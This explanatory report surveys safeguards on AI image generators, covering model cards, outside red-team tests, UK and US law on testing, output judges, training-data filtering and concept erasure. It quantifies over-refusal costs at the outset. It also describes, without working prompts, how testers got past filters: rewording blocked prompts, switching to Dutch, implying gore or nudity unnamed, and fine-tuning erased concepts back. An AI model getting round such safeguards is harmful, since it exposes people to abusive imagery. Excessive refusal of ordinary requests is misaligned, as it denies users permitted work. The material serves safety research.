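If one request in 1,000 is hostile, the chat model's refusals would prevent about 64,000 unsafe outcomes a week at the rate measured in 2025. Wrongly refusing an extra 0.3% of everyday requests would add about 12 million refusals a week, or nearly 190 for each unsafe outcome prevented. The estimate applies 2025 rates to a much larger service and excludes any accidental unsafe pictures that the refusals also stop.

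### What companies publish and what they leave out

Other companies publish much less. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image describes safety tests but doesn't give the results. Neither xAI nor Midjourney appears to have published error rates for its image filters. Outsiders therefore can't tell from published figures whether these companies' filters are better or worse than OpenAI's.

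OpenAI's disclosure of its tests is uneven. For Images 2.0, it collected 772 images that could help someone make a biological weapon and tested how well its safety model recognises such images. It reports only that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its text safeguards. For Images 2.5, it reports the same result without saying how many images it used. Neither model's card includes a rate of wrong refusals or the test prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. OpenAI is still publishing cards, and *Deployment safety*, its index of safety documents, also lists one for Images 2.6.

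In November 2026 OpenAI published a more detailed document, a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on restricted data from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The average detection rate can hide large differences between racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups tested. It missed about 39% of the images in the first group and 10% to 16% in the others, so if the test images are representative, abuse images of Black children are between two and a half and four times as likely to go undetected.

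The cause is unknown. Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, and that a classifier trained on another collection, such as the British police database, might perform quite differently. They expect other companies' classifiers to have similar biases, but those companies publish no model cards. OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't break down results by the people depicted either, so an overall failure rate near 1% could hide a similar gap.

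Rodriguez and colleagues identify companies' fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to publishing such figures, but reply that hiding a weakness doesn't remove it. They add that organisations using a classifier need its error rates to decide where to set the threshold and when to ask for human review. An organisation that knew only the average recall would have no reason to suspect that it was missing so many images of Black children.

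## Outside tests of products in use

Journalists, students and security companies also test image generators, as ordinary customers. They choose their own prompts and can publish results that a provider might prefer to keep private. But they get only a picture, a refusal or an error message for each attempt, so they usually can't tell which check failed.

### Plain requests for false news pictures

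Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator built into its Gemini chatbot, on 20 November 2025. Within two weeks, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, had tested whether the generator would illustrate hoaxes. *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) describes the test. Analysts took 30 false claims that had recently spread online, five each about health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, major brands and Russian influence operations, and turned each into a short prompt. The generator produced a convincing picture for all 30 on the first attempt. One showed a Russian passport for the Ukrainian president, and another showed a graph suggesting that measles protects people against cancer.

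Thirty prompts is a small sample, but that hardly matters because the generator accepted all of them. If it accepted only 90% of such prompts, the chance of it accepting 30 in a row would be about 4% (0.9³⁰).

It is less clear what Google's rules required. Google had no stated ban on pictures of public figures or company logos. Its general policy forbids misleading people about elections or health "in order to deceive", but a satirist or a teacher could have an honest use for the same pictures. The test therefore shows that Google had no working check on this kind of request, but not how well such a check would withstand attempts to get past it.

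NewsGuard counted nine prompts that involved public figures, so a simple ban on such figures would have left the other 21. To stop those, a filter would have to detect that the claims were false, which may be possible for some of them. One prompt concerned a post supposedly written by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. NewsGuard didn't name her, but her name appeared in the finished picture, apparently because the model had searched for it. A system that can look up who runs a company can also look for evidence that she wrote the post. It would have more trouble with an hour-old rumour that nobody has yet confirmed or denied.

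NewsGuard didn't test any true claims, so a generator that refused every picture of a news broadcast would have done very well, although it would have been useless to a newspaper illustrating an article about hoaxes. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it licenses its data on false claims to other companies.

Google asked to see the pictures but didn't comment on them. When NewsGuard asked Gemini about its guardrails, it replied that it had some to stop it from knowingly generating false information on topics of public interest, but a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence of what they do.

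Similar tests were common before the 2024 US election. That March, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried 40 election prompts on each of four generators and got misleading pictures in 41% of attempts, most often from Midjourney. In August, a NewsGuard audit confirmed that Midjourney was blocking all requests for pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, so its March result no longer applied to those two men.

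### The same requests in Dutch

Most tests use English prompts. Pladet's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (2024), compared English with Dutch. Pladet wrote 500 openly violent and 500 openly sexual prompts in each language and sent them to DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

DALL·E 3 blocked 95% of the sexual prompts in English and 94% in Dutch, a difference of about five prompts out of 500. Such similar rates would be expected from a service that translates every prompt into English first. It was much more permissive with violent prompts, blocking almost half of those in English and somewhat more of those in Dutch.

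Stable Diffusion blocked 58% of the sexual prompts in English but only 11% in Dutch. It blocked no violent prompts in either language. Its built-in filter checks the finished picture for sexual content, and may have blocked fewer Dutch prompts because fewer of them produced sexual pictures. The generator learned mostly from English captions, so if it couldn't interpret a Dutch prompt, it would often have drawn something harmless, and the filter would correctly have let it through. Leng and colleagues found the same problem with Chinese prompts, which made two newer versions of Stable Diffusion look perfectly safe.

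Pladet also warns that a lower blocking rate doesn't necessarily mean more unsafe pictures. But the thesis reports one weakness in Dutch, which appeared when Pladet reworded the sexual prompts that Stable Diffusion had blocked. The numbers below are calculated from the thesis's percentages and prompt counts.

| Stable Diffusion 1.5, sexual prompts | English | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 500 | 500 |
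| Blocked | 288 (58%) | 57 (11%) |
| Blocked again after rewording | 216 (75%) | 21 (37%) |
| Pictures from reworded prompts | 72 | 36 |
| Pictures not rated safe | 5 (7%) | 4 (11%) |

The difference in blocking is large, but the difference in harm is only five pictures against four. Pladet also found no significant drop in how well the Dutch pictures matched their prompts, which counts against the idea that the generator misunderstood Dutch. But with only 36 Dutch pictures, the comparison could have missed any drop that wasn't large.

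A high blocking rate can also hide how bad the remaining pictures are. DALL·E 3 blocked far more violent prompts than Stable Diffusion, but the violent pictures it produced often got worse safety ratings.

These results may not apply to other languages, because Dutch is closely related to English and translation programs handle it well. A language with fewer speakers and less text online would be a harder test. OpenAI has since replaced DALL·E 3, so the thesis is now mainly useful for its method. Testers who compare languages have to look at the pictures as well as count the refusals.

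### Requests that never asked for the harm

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to make gory and sexualised pictures with a prompt that asked for neither. OpenAI replied that it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, but Mindgard said a slightly changed version still worked.

The following month, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that Mindgard had obtained nude and bloody pictures from Grok, again without explicitly asking for them. SpaceXAI, the company now behind Grok, did not respond to Axios. It warns in its terms that users may get sexual or violent results if they choose certain features or use suggestive language.

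In most of the searches described so far, the user had a forbidden picture in mind and looked for a mild way to describe it. A careful filter has some chance of detecting that intent. According to both reports, Mindgard's prompts didn't describe a forbidden picture, so a filter could interpret them correctly and still find nothing to refuse. The chance that such a prompt leads to a harmful picture, r(p) in the theory above, was high because of the generator, not the wording.

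A provider can find such a prompt only by running it. It can then block the prompt, but this works much like adding an entry to a word list, and small changes to the prompt may get round it. The finished picture is easier to judge than the prompt. OpenAI checks both prompts and pictures, so both checks must have let these pictures through. One picture the BBC saw showed a dead young woman covered in blood. OpenAI's guidelines allow extreme gore only where the context makes it appropriate, such as in news or art, and a request with no stated subject provides no such context.

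A prompt like this is less useful to someone who wants a particular picture, because the generator chooses what to show. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that people could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of a chosen person. Axios doesn't report seeing one made with Grok. The more immediate danger is to people who copy a prompt without knowing what it does. They haven't tried to evade moderation, so an account ban would punish the wrong person. They may also see something they'd never have asked for. Mindgard's researcher said the pictures had left him in tears.

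### How much weight these tests can bear

One forbidden picture proves that a service can fail. To estimate how often it fails, a reader also needs to know how many attempts the tester made. NewsGuard and Pladet give that number, but the reports on Mindgard's work don't.

Axios ran into this problem when its reporters tried the prompt on Grok, which refused every time. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both results can be true, because if one attempt in ten succeeds, a reporter who tries five times has a 59% chance of seeing only refusals. The safeguards might also have changed between the two tests, or Grok might have treated the user accounts differently. Nobody can say which explanation is right without a count of attempts from both sides.

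Failed attacks rarely make the news, which distorts the picture further. If 50 teams each spend a week trying to get past a filter, and each has a 2% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will succeed and have a result to show a journalist. The headline would be much the same if 40 of the 50 teams succeeded, even though the filter would be far weaker.

Some testers also have a commercial interest in finding problems. Mindgard sells red-teaming, which means attacking a system on the owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, so it benefits when companies worry about theirs. This interest is a reason to be sceptical of its predictions, such as Garraghan's suspicion that a longer search would turn up material serious enough to interest the police. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the pictures, because the BBC saw some of them and saw how the researchers prompted ChatGPT,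 and Axios reviewed the prompt and a video of it working.

The BBC reports that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no commercial interest in the results, found ways past the safeguards of every AI system it tested. This finding covers harmful requests in general, so it supports the view that such failures are common but doesn't give a rate for images.

The results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the BBC contacted it, so anyone who tried Mindgard's original prompt after publication was testing a different system. In September OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5, and says the new model's main safeguards have the same foundations as those of Images 2.0, with additions for new risks. A failure found in June may no longer occur, but the shared foundations are a reason to test for it again.

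Outsiders usually can't repeat these tests, because the BBC and Axios reasonably withheld their prompts. Testers could make their claims easier to check without publishing the wording by reporting the date, the version, and the number of attempts and successes, and by letting a second group run the prompt in confidence. The journalists who watched Mindgard's demonstrations provided a partial check, but they couldn't tell from watching a success how many failures came before it.

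Even with these weaknesses, outside tests can find problems that a provider's own tests miss. OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts it wrote to produce forbidden pictures. People writing such a set might not think of a prompt that asks for nothing forbidden, and adding one would barely change the average.

One prompt can still do a lot of damage if it spreads. If a prompt worked half the time and 100,000 people each tried it once, it would produce 50,000 unsafe pictures. That is more than the 44,000 that OpenAI's whole service would show in a week if one request in 1,000 were hostile. So a service with a low average failure rate can still have a serious failure that one outsider can find and others can copy.

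Publicity also seems to get problems fixed faster, though the evidence here is a single case. Mindgard first alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated response. The researchers think OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, though the block was easy to get round. OpenAI did more after the BBC got in touch.

### Images that testers may not make

Nobody can lawfully run most of these tests for child sexual abuse material. In Britain it is a crime to make, possess or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones, even with good intentions. The government acknowledged in a House of Lords debate in November 2025 that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Hanson (2025), the minister responsible, writes in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies are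 "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they try to find out whether their models can make this material.

The difficulty is worse for people outside the company. A developer can test its prompt filter without running the generator, so no image is produced even if the filter fails. A customer of a hosted service can't separate the two. If the service refuses a request, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked that time. To discover the most serious kind of failure, the tester has to commit a crime by making an illegal image.

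Testers instead use stand-ins, lawful pictures that pose a similar problem for the filter. A good stand-in exists for sexual deepfakes of adults. The British offence of creating a fake intimate image depends on the lack of consent, so a tester can upload a photograph of an adult volunteer who has agreed to the test. The filter can't verify the agreement, so it should respond as it would to a photograph of somebody who had never been asked.

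There is no equivalent for children, because a child's agreement would not make the image legal. Researchers have to use a stand-in, such as harmless pictures of children, and assume that the result carries over, though it may not. Such a test would miss the protection added by checks designed for child abuse images, such as OpenAI's, and could also miss a weakness that affects only the real material.

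### Britain's plan for authorised testers

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, provides a way round this problem. Section 111 lets the government create a legal defence for people it authorises to test technology. They may test whether somebody has built or adapted a tool to make prohibited material, or whether people could use it to do so. The second kind of test matters most for ordinary image generators, since nobody designed them to make abuse images.

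The plan originally covered only child sexual abuse material. In November 2025 the government widened it to include extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. The offences listed in the Act now include creating a fake intimate image of an adult and asking someone else to create one.

Ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as testers, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. They could also authorise civil servants. The UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that the rules may set conditions and fees, and allow ministers to suspend or withdraw an authorisation. A tester who breaks the conditions could be fined. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government planned an expert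 group to help prevent leaks and look after the researchers' wellbeing.

Section 111 has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to write the defence into regulations, which Parliament must then approve. The defence doesn't protect a tester until those regulations are in force and ministers have authorised that tester.

The government says it left the details to regulations because AI changes quickly and the conditions will be technical. This is sensible, but it means the Act leaves open the important questions of whether authorised testers may publish what they find and whether a company can keep a bad result private. The scheme will also do little for outsiders such as Pladet or Mindgard's researchers if only developers and a few charities qualify.

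The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners argued the plan did not go far enough. One gap is that section 111 permits testing but does not require it, so a careless developer can choose not to apply.

Another part of the Act may give some developers a reason to test anyway. Since 29 June it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool on anyone without consent. A company that had never tested its filter would find this hard to prove.

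### Legal risk in the United States

American testers face a similar risk. Federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess child sexual abuse material, including computer-made images that look like photographs of real children, and it has traditionally made no general exception for safety testing. The law gives a narrow defence to people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them. This defence covers only possession, so it is little help to testers whose prompts produced the images.

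Testing for other kinds of content carries less serious risks. OpenAI's policies forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards, so a researcher who searches for prompts without permission may lose the account needed for the work. In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed a "safe harbour", under which companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. That would help with tests for gore, propaganda or false news pictures. But a company can't waive the criminal law, so tests for child abuse images would need protection from legislators, as in the British scheme. Even with British authorisation, a tester whose prompts run on computers in the United States would also be subject to American law.

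## What other safeguards add

A prompt filter screens each request before the generator draws anything, usually without regard to the user's earlier requests. Other safeguards check the finished picture, change what the generator can draw, act on the user's account, or help people identify the picture later. The evidence is much stronger for some of these safeguards than for others.

### Checking the finished picture

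Output moderation can catch a harmful picture from an acceptable prompt. It also works against many searched prompts, because the picture still has to show what the user wanted, however mild the wording. In OpenAI's April test, the image check caught 87.3% of the violating pictures.

The simplest output check is an image classifier, which works like the text classifiers that score prompts but is trained on labelled pictures. *HOSE* (2026) describes the checker that Stable Diffusion's developers supplied, which replaces flagged pictures with a black or placeholder image.

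A multimodal judge is a language model that also accepts pictures. It checks a picture against a written policy and can explain its verdict. *SafeVision* (2025) has one mode that only classifies and another that follows a policy and gives explanations. Judges can be fairly small. Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) has 4 billion parameters.

Some kinds of harm are much easier to see than others. *SingGuard* (2026) reports tests in which judges saw only the picture. It scores them by F1, which combines precision and recall:

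F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best judges scored a perfect 1.0 on a set of violent pictures, but none scored above 0.87 on hateful memes. A meme may pair an ordinary photograph with a caption that would be harmless elsewhere, so judging it requires reading the text, interpreting the photograph and knowing something about the group being mocked.

Judges also have trouble when the rules change. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 265 pictures with an average of seven or eight sets of rules. Nearly all the pictures were acceptable under some sets and forbidden under others. For example, a medical site might allow nudity in a teaching picture, while a children's service would not. Besides F1, they used a policy-shift score, which gives credit only when a judge correctly changes its answer about the same picture. Both scores are given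 here out of 100.

| Judge | F1 | Policy-shift score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard (7 billion parameters) | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 | 6.0 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.0 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.1 s |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 | 0.13 s |
| People | 90.1 | – | – |

ShieldGemma 2 was right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. Song and colleagues chose borderline pictures, so these scores are lower than a judge would get on everyday pictures. Their own model also had an advantage, because half the test used the same family of policies as its training. On the other half, which used unfamiliar policies, Gemini 3 Flash had a higher F1 than their model (74.2 against 67.0).

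Even a perfect judge can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented or how someone will caption it later. Also giving the judge the prompt can help, and OpenAI trains its safety reasoning model to consider the intent behind a prompt. But this only catches users who state a bad purpose.

### Removing children from the training data

An output check can only act on a picture that already exists. Making child sexual abuse material may itself be a crime, so a generator that can't make it would be better. Developers can try to build one by removing pictures from the training data.

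A generator can combine things it learned separately, so removing the illegal pictures from its training data is not enough. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may still be able to produce sexual images of children. Child-safety organisations such as Thorn therefore recommend that developers remove pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these recommendations.

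Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) ran the first test of concept filtering in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They removed images of children from the training data and left adult sexual content in because "child" is easier to define. The developers of an earlier model had taken the more drastic option of removing all images of people. Their model could no longer draw a person, and few customers would want such a generator.

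The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children, using about 12,000 hand-labelled pictures. The best method, which used both the picture and its caption, found 93.9% of the pictures that showed children but also wrongly flagged 35% of those that didn't. At that detection rate, it would miss about 8.5 million pictures of children in a dataset of 2 billion pictures, 7% of which show children.

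Creţu and colleagues then trained generators from scratch, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1. They used two datasets, a general one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34.3 million pictures with faces. For each, they trained one model on the full dataset and another on a filtered version, keeping everything else the same. They estimate that filtering left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger one.

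Creţu and colleagues tested whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses, a lawful stand-in for abuse material. The glasses replaced the sexual content as a second concept that the generator has to combine with a child and that can change how the child looks. Paid raters judged the pictures, and a picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. From the success rate, the researchers calculated how many attempts someone would need for a 95% chance of at least one success.

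Filtering lowered the success rate for people who can only send prompts, as on a hosted service, but roughly a quarter of their attempts still succeeded. They needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success with the smaller dataset, and at most 9 with the larger one. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to protect commercial models even less, because commercial datasets are far larger and would have many more images of children left after filtering.

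Filtering had a clearer effect on age. Raters put the average age of the children at about 15 in pictures from the filtered models and between 7 and 8 in pictures from the unfiltered ones. Because anyone under 18 is counted as a child, the count of attempts understates how much harder filtering made it to get a picture of a young child.

Filtering did almost nothing to stop people who can alter the model. After further training, a filtered model needed at most one more attempt than an unfiltered one, although the children still looked about three years older. Filtering also made no significant difference to whether an altered model could depict a particular real child.

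A better detector would not solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the model could not have seen it. No prompt they tried produced the character. After further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses.

Filtering also had side effects. Prompts for "mother" produced older women, and the model trained on faces became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most of its playground pictures had included children. When the researchers switched to a detector with fewer false alarms, some of these problems went away, but new ones appeared.

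Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. The result for open-weight models is stronger because it held even for a concept entirely absent from the training data. The number of attempts needed on a hosted service is less certain, because combining a child with sexual content may be easier or harder for a generator than combining a child with glasses.

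The test also left out every other safeguard. Suppose a quarter of attempts succeed on the filtered model alone, so that a 95% chance of at least one success takes 11 attempts. If the service's other checks let through only one forbidden picture in 25, the success rate falls to 1% and the number of attempts rises to 299. A weak safeguard can therefore be worth combining with others. Creţu and colleagues agree that researchers should study such combinations, but warn that small obstacles may not deter highly motivated offenders who can use several accounts.

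### Removing a concept from a finished model

Retraining a generator from scratch is expensive, so researchers also try to remove concepts from existing models. They usually adjust some of the network's parameters so that, for example, a prompt for nudity produces a clothed person, while trying to keep the model's other pictures unchanged. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives three requirements: the concept no longer appears, its synonyms don't bring it back, and unrelated concepts survive. A method that met all three would make many gaps in the prompt filter harmless, because a prompt that got through would no longer produce the forbidden picture.

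Current methods for removing a concept from a model often only make it rarer. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, tested nine methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They ran 200 prompts once each and set aside those that still produced nudity. They ran the rest 20 more times with different starting noise, and nudity appeared in 1% to 55% of these pictures, depending on the method.

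In *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), the same group measured the side effects of removal. It gave the altered models harmless prompts that require several details to be right at once, such as a green banana and a brown dog. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Method | Nudity returned with new noise | Change in score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1% | −48.2% |
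| ACE | 4% | 0.0% |
| ESD | 7% | −10.5% |
| RECELER | 12% | −6.7% |
| MACE | 22% | −16.6% |
| UCE | 25% | +1.2% |
| EAP | 25% | −6.7% |
| SAFREE | 31% | −7.8% |
| FMN | 55% | −3.5% |

SalUn removed nudity best but badly damaged the model's other pictures. EraseDiff removed all nudity in one of the tests but lost 84% of its score on harmless prompts. ACE is more encouraging because its average score didn't change, although it became 31% worse at placing objects correctly relative to each other.

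Image quality held up better than the ability to follow complicated prompts. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real photographs. A lower score means a closer match. The original model scored 17.8. Eight of the nine methods in the table scored between 16.7 and 18.9, and the ninth, SalUn, scored 23.0.

Even ACE's 4% rate is high when a user can keep trying. If the risk were the same for every prompt, 50 runs would have an 87% chance of bringing nudity back at least once. Komaei Koma and colleagues reduced the problem by concentrating the removal on the starting noise that still produced nudity. For the four methods they improved, the rate at which nudity returned fell from 4–25% to 0.5–10%.

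Removal also tends to work less well when a prompt describes a concept without naming it. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five removal methods on 206 concepts. After MACE removed an everyday object, the object was absent from 98.6% of pictures when the prompt named it, but from only 70.5% when the prompt gave a long description instead. Removing one concept also made models worse at drawing similar ones. For example, a model with bicycles removed had trouble with motorbikes. Most altered models took about two to eight times as long to make a picture.

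Newer methods are getting better at removing concepts while keeping pictures faithful to their prompts. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes one that raised the average removal rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 14% to 97%, while a score for how well pictures match their prompts fell only from 25.8 to 24.6. A competing method removed the concepts completely, but its matching score dropped to 14.1. These are the developers' own results.

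George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, found that concepts removed from a model can come back after further training, even when that training has nothing to do with them. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that many users train a model further to get a particular style and don't know that this can weaken its safeguards. It adds that the same can happen on hosted services that let customers adapt a model. Concept removal is therefore most useful where the provider controls the model and retests it after every update.

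### Turning a harmful request into a harmless picture

A provider can also train the generator to respond differently without changing its abilities, as OpenAI did with its "thinking" mode. This helps with prompts that the filter misses. It may also slow a user's search for a prompt that works, because a user who gets a refusal knows that a check was triggered, while a harmless picture is harder to interpret.

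The results differ greatly by subject. In OpenAI's September tests with hostile prompts, the new Sunburst model made a safe picture for 87.7% of the hateful prompts, a statistically significant improvement over 82.7% for Images 2.0. For sexual prompts, both models made a safe picture only 10.4% of the time. OpenAI counts a picture as safe even if it came out harmless because the generator misunderstood the prompt, so the figures don't show how much the training contributed.

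Like prompt rewriting, this can give a user with a legitimate request a subtly wrong picture. After a refusal, the user at least knows to rephrase or look elsewhere.

### Acting on the account

Account measures let a provider connect one attempt with the next, which the prompt filter cannot do. The provider can limit how many pictures a user makes, review or close accounts with many refusals, and report crimes.

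Suppose each attempt has a probability s of producing the forbidden picture and a probability b of getting the account closed first. The chance of success before a ban is

s / (s + b)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the account closed, a user succeeds before losing the account about 17% of the time. If the provider raises the chance of closure to 20%, that falls to about 5%. But a user who can open five accounts has a 60% chance of success at the lower closure rate and a 22% chance at the higher one, so the number of accounts a person can open matters as much as how quickly the provider closes them.

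Identity checks could reduce that number by tying each account to a person, and they would make reports to the police more useful. But every honest user would have to hand over a document or payment details, even to make harmless images. Stolen credentials would also still work; Microsoft alleged in a lawsuit that they were used to resell access to DALL-E. In January 2026, X limited Grok's public image-making to paying users, a mild form of identity check. X banned bikini edits six days later, so it is hard to tell how much the payment rule achieved.

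Bans also hit some innocent users. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's image generator wrongly refused 0.7% of everyday prompts. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 ordinary requests a year would be refused about seven times. A service that closed accounts after five refusals would ban many innocent customers, so services have to weigh how serious each refused request was and have people review the doubtful cases.

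Tracing misuse is harder when the generator sits inside another company's app, because thousands of people may share one developer's account. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for such developers, asks them to send a stable, anonymised identifier for each user. OpenAI can then trace abuse to one person and is less likely to cut off the whole app. The guide also recommends rate limits, permanent bans and watching for banned users who return, but gives no figures for how much misuse these measures prevent.

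For child sexual abuse material, the guide recommends both hash matching and a classifier. Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with fingerprints of known abuse images, and works even if someone has resized the file. NCMEC now offers a list of fingerprints for known AI-made material, but hash matching can't recognise newly generated pictures, so those need a classifier. OpenAI's free moderation tool is not enough for this, because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

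Developers who find such material should report it to NCMEC or a local hotline, with details such as internet addresses and device identifiers that help police find the person responsible. A report comes too late to prevent the first picture, but it can lead to an arrest, which can stop an offender more effectively than refusing a prompt.

### Marks that show where a picture came from

Provenance marks help people identify a generated picture after it has left the service. C2PA is an industry standard for metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as which tool made it. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the picture itself. OpenAI uses both because metadata is easily lost when people copy or repost a file, while a watermark can survive more handling.

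These marks help most with false news photographs, where the harm depends on people believing the picture. A newsroom that finds a mark on a picture of an explosion can warn its readers within minutes. The marks do much less for the victim of a sexual deepfake, who may suffer even if every viewer knows the picture is fake. They could still help an investigator identify the company whose service made the picture and ask it for the account records.

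A missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 suspicious pictures, half of them AI-made, and 60% of the AI-made ones have a readable mark. Of the 70 pictures without one, 20 (29%) are AI-made. OpenAI acknowledges that no single method solves the problem. A mark also doesn't show whether a picture is misleading, since an honest illustration and a hoax from the same generator would have the same mark.

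### What is left for open-weight models

Someone who runs an open-weight model privately can skip the prompt and output checks, and has no account that a provider could close. Supplying a checker with the model is still worthwhile because it protects people who don't want to see gory pictures they never asked for, and a company that builds a service on the model can keep the checker on or add a better one.

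Only data filtering and concept removal stay with a downloaded model, because they are built into its parameters. Both can stop a casual user who simply types a request. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0, for instance, removed explicit pictures from its training data, although Creţu and colleagues cite later studies in which it still produced sexual images. Neither safeguard has held up well against further training. Creţu and colleagues suggest that altering a secure open-weight model for a forbidden purpose should be about as hard as training one from scratch, but the defences they tested fall far short of that.

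Releasing a safer version of a model doesn't remove the old ones from use. Researchers in 2026 were still running experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and offenders can keep using old models too. Developers can therefore act most effectively before release, when they can still test what the model produces after alteration and choose not to publish its parameters.

After release, most of the remaining protection comes from outside the model. Police can prosecute people who make or share illegal pictures, and social networks can detect and remove them. Regulators can act against websites that sell access to a model for undressing people, as the EU's new ban allows. These measures work best when a picture or a service becomes public, so they may all miss an offender who makes pictures at home and never shares them.
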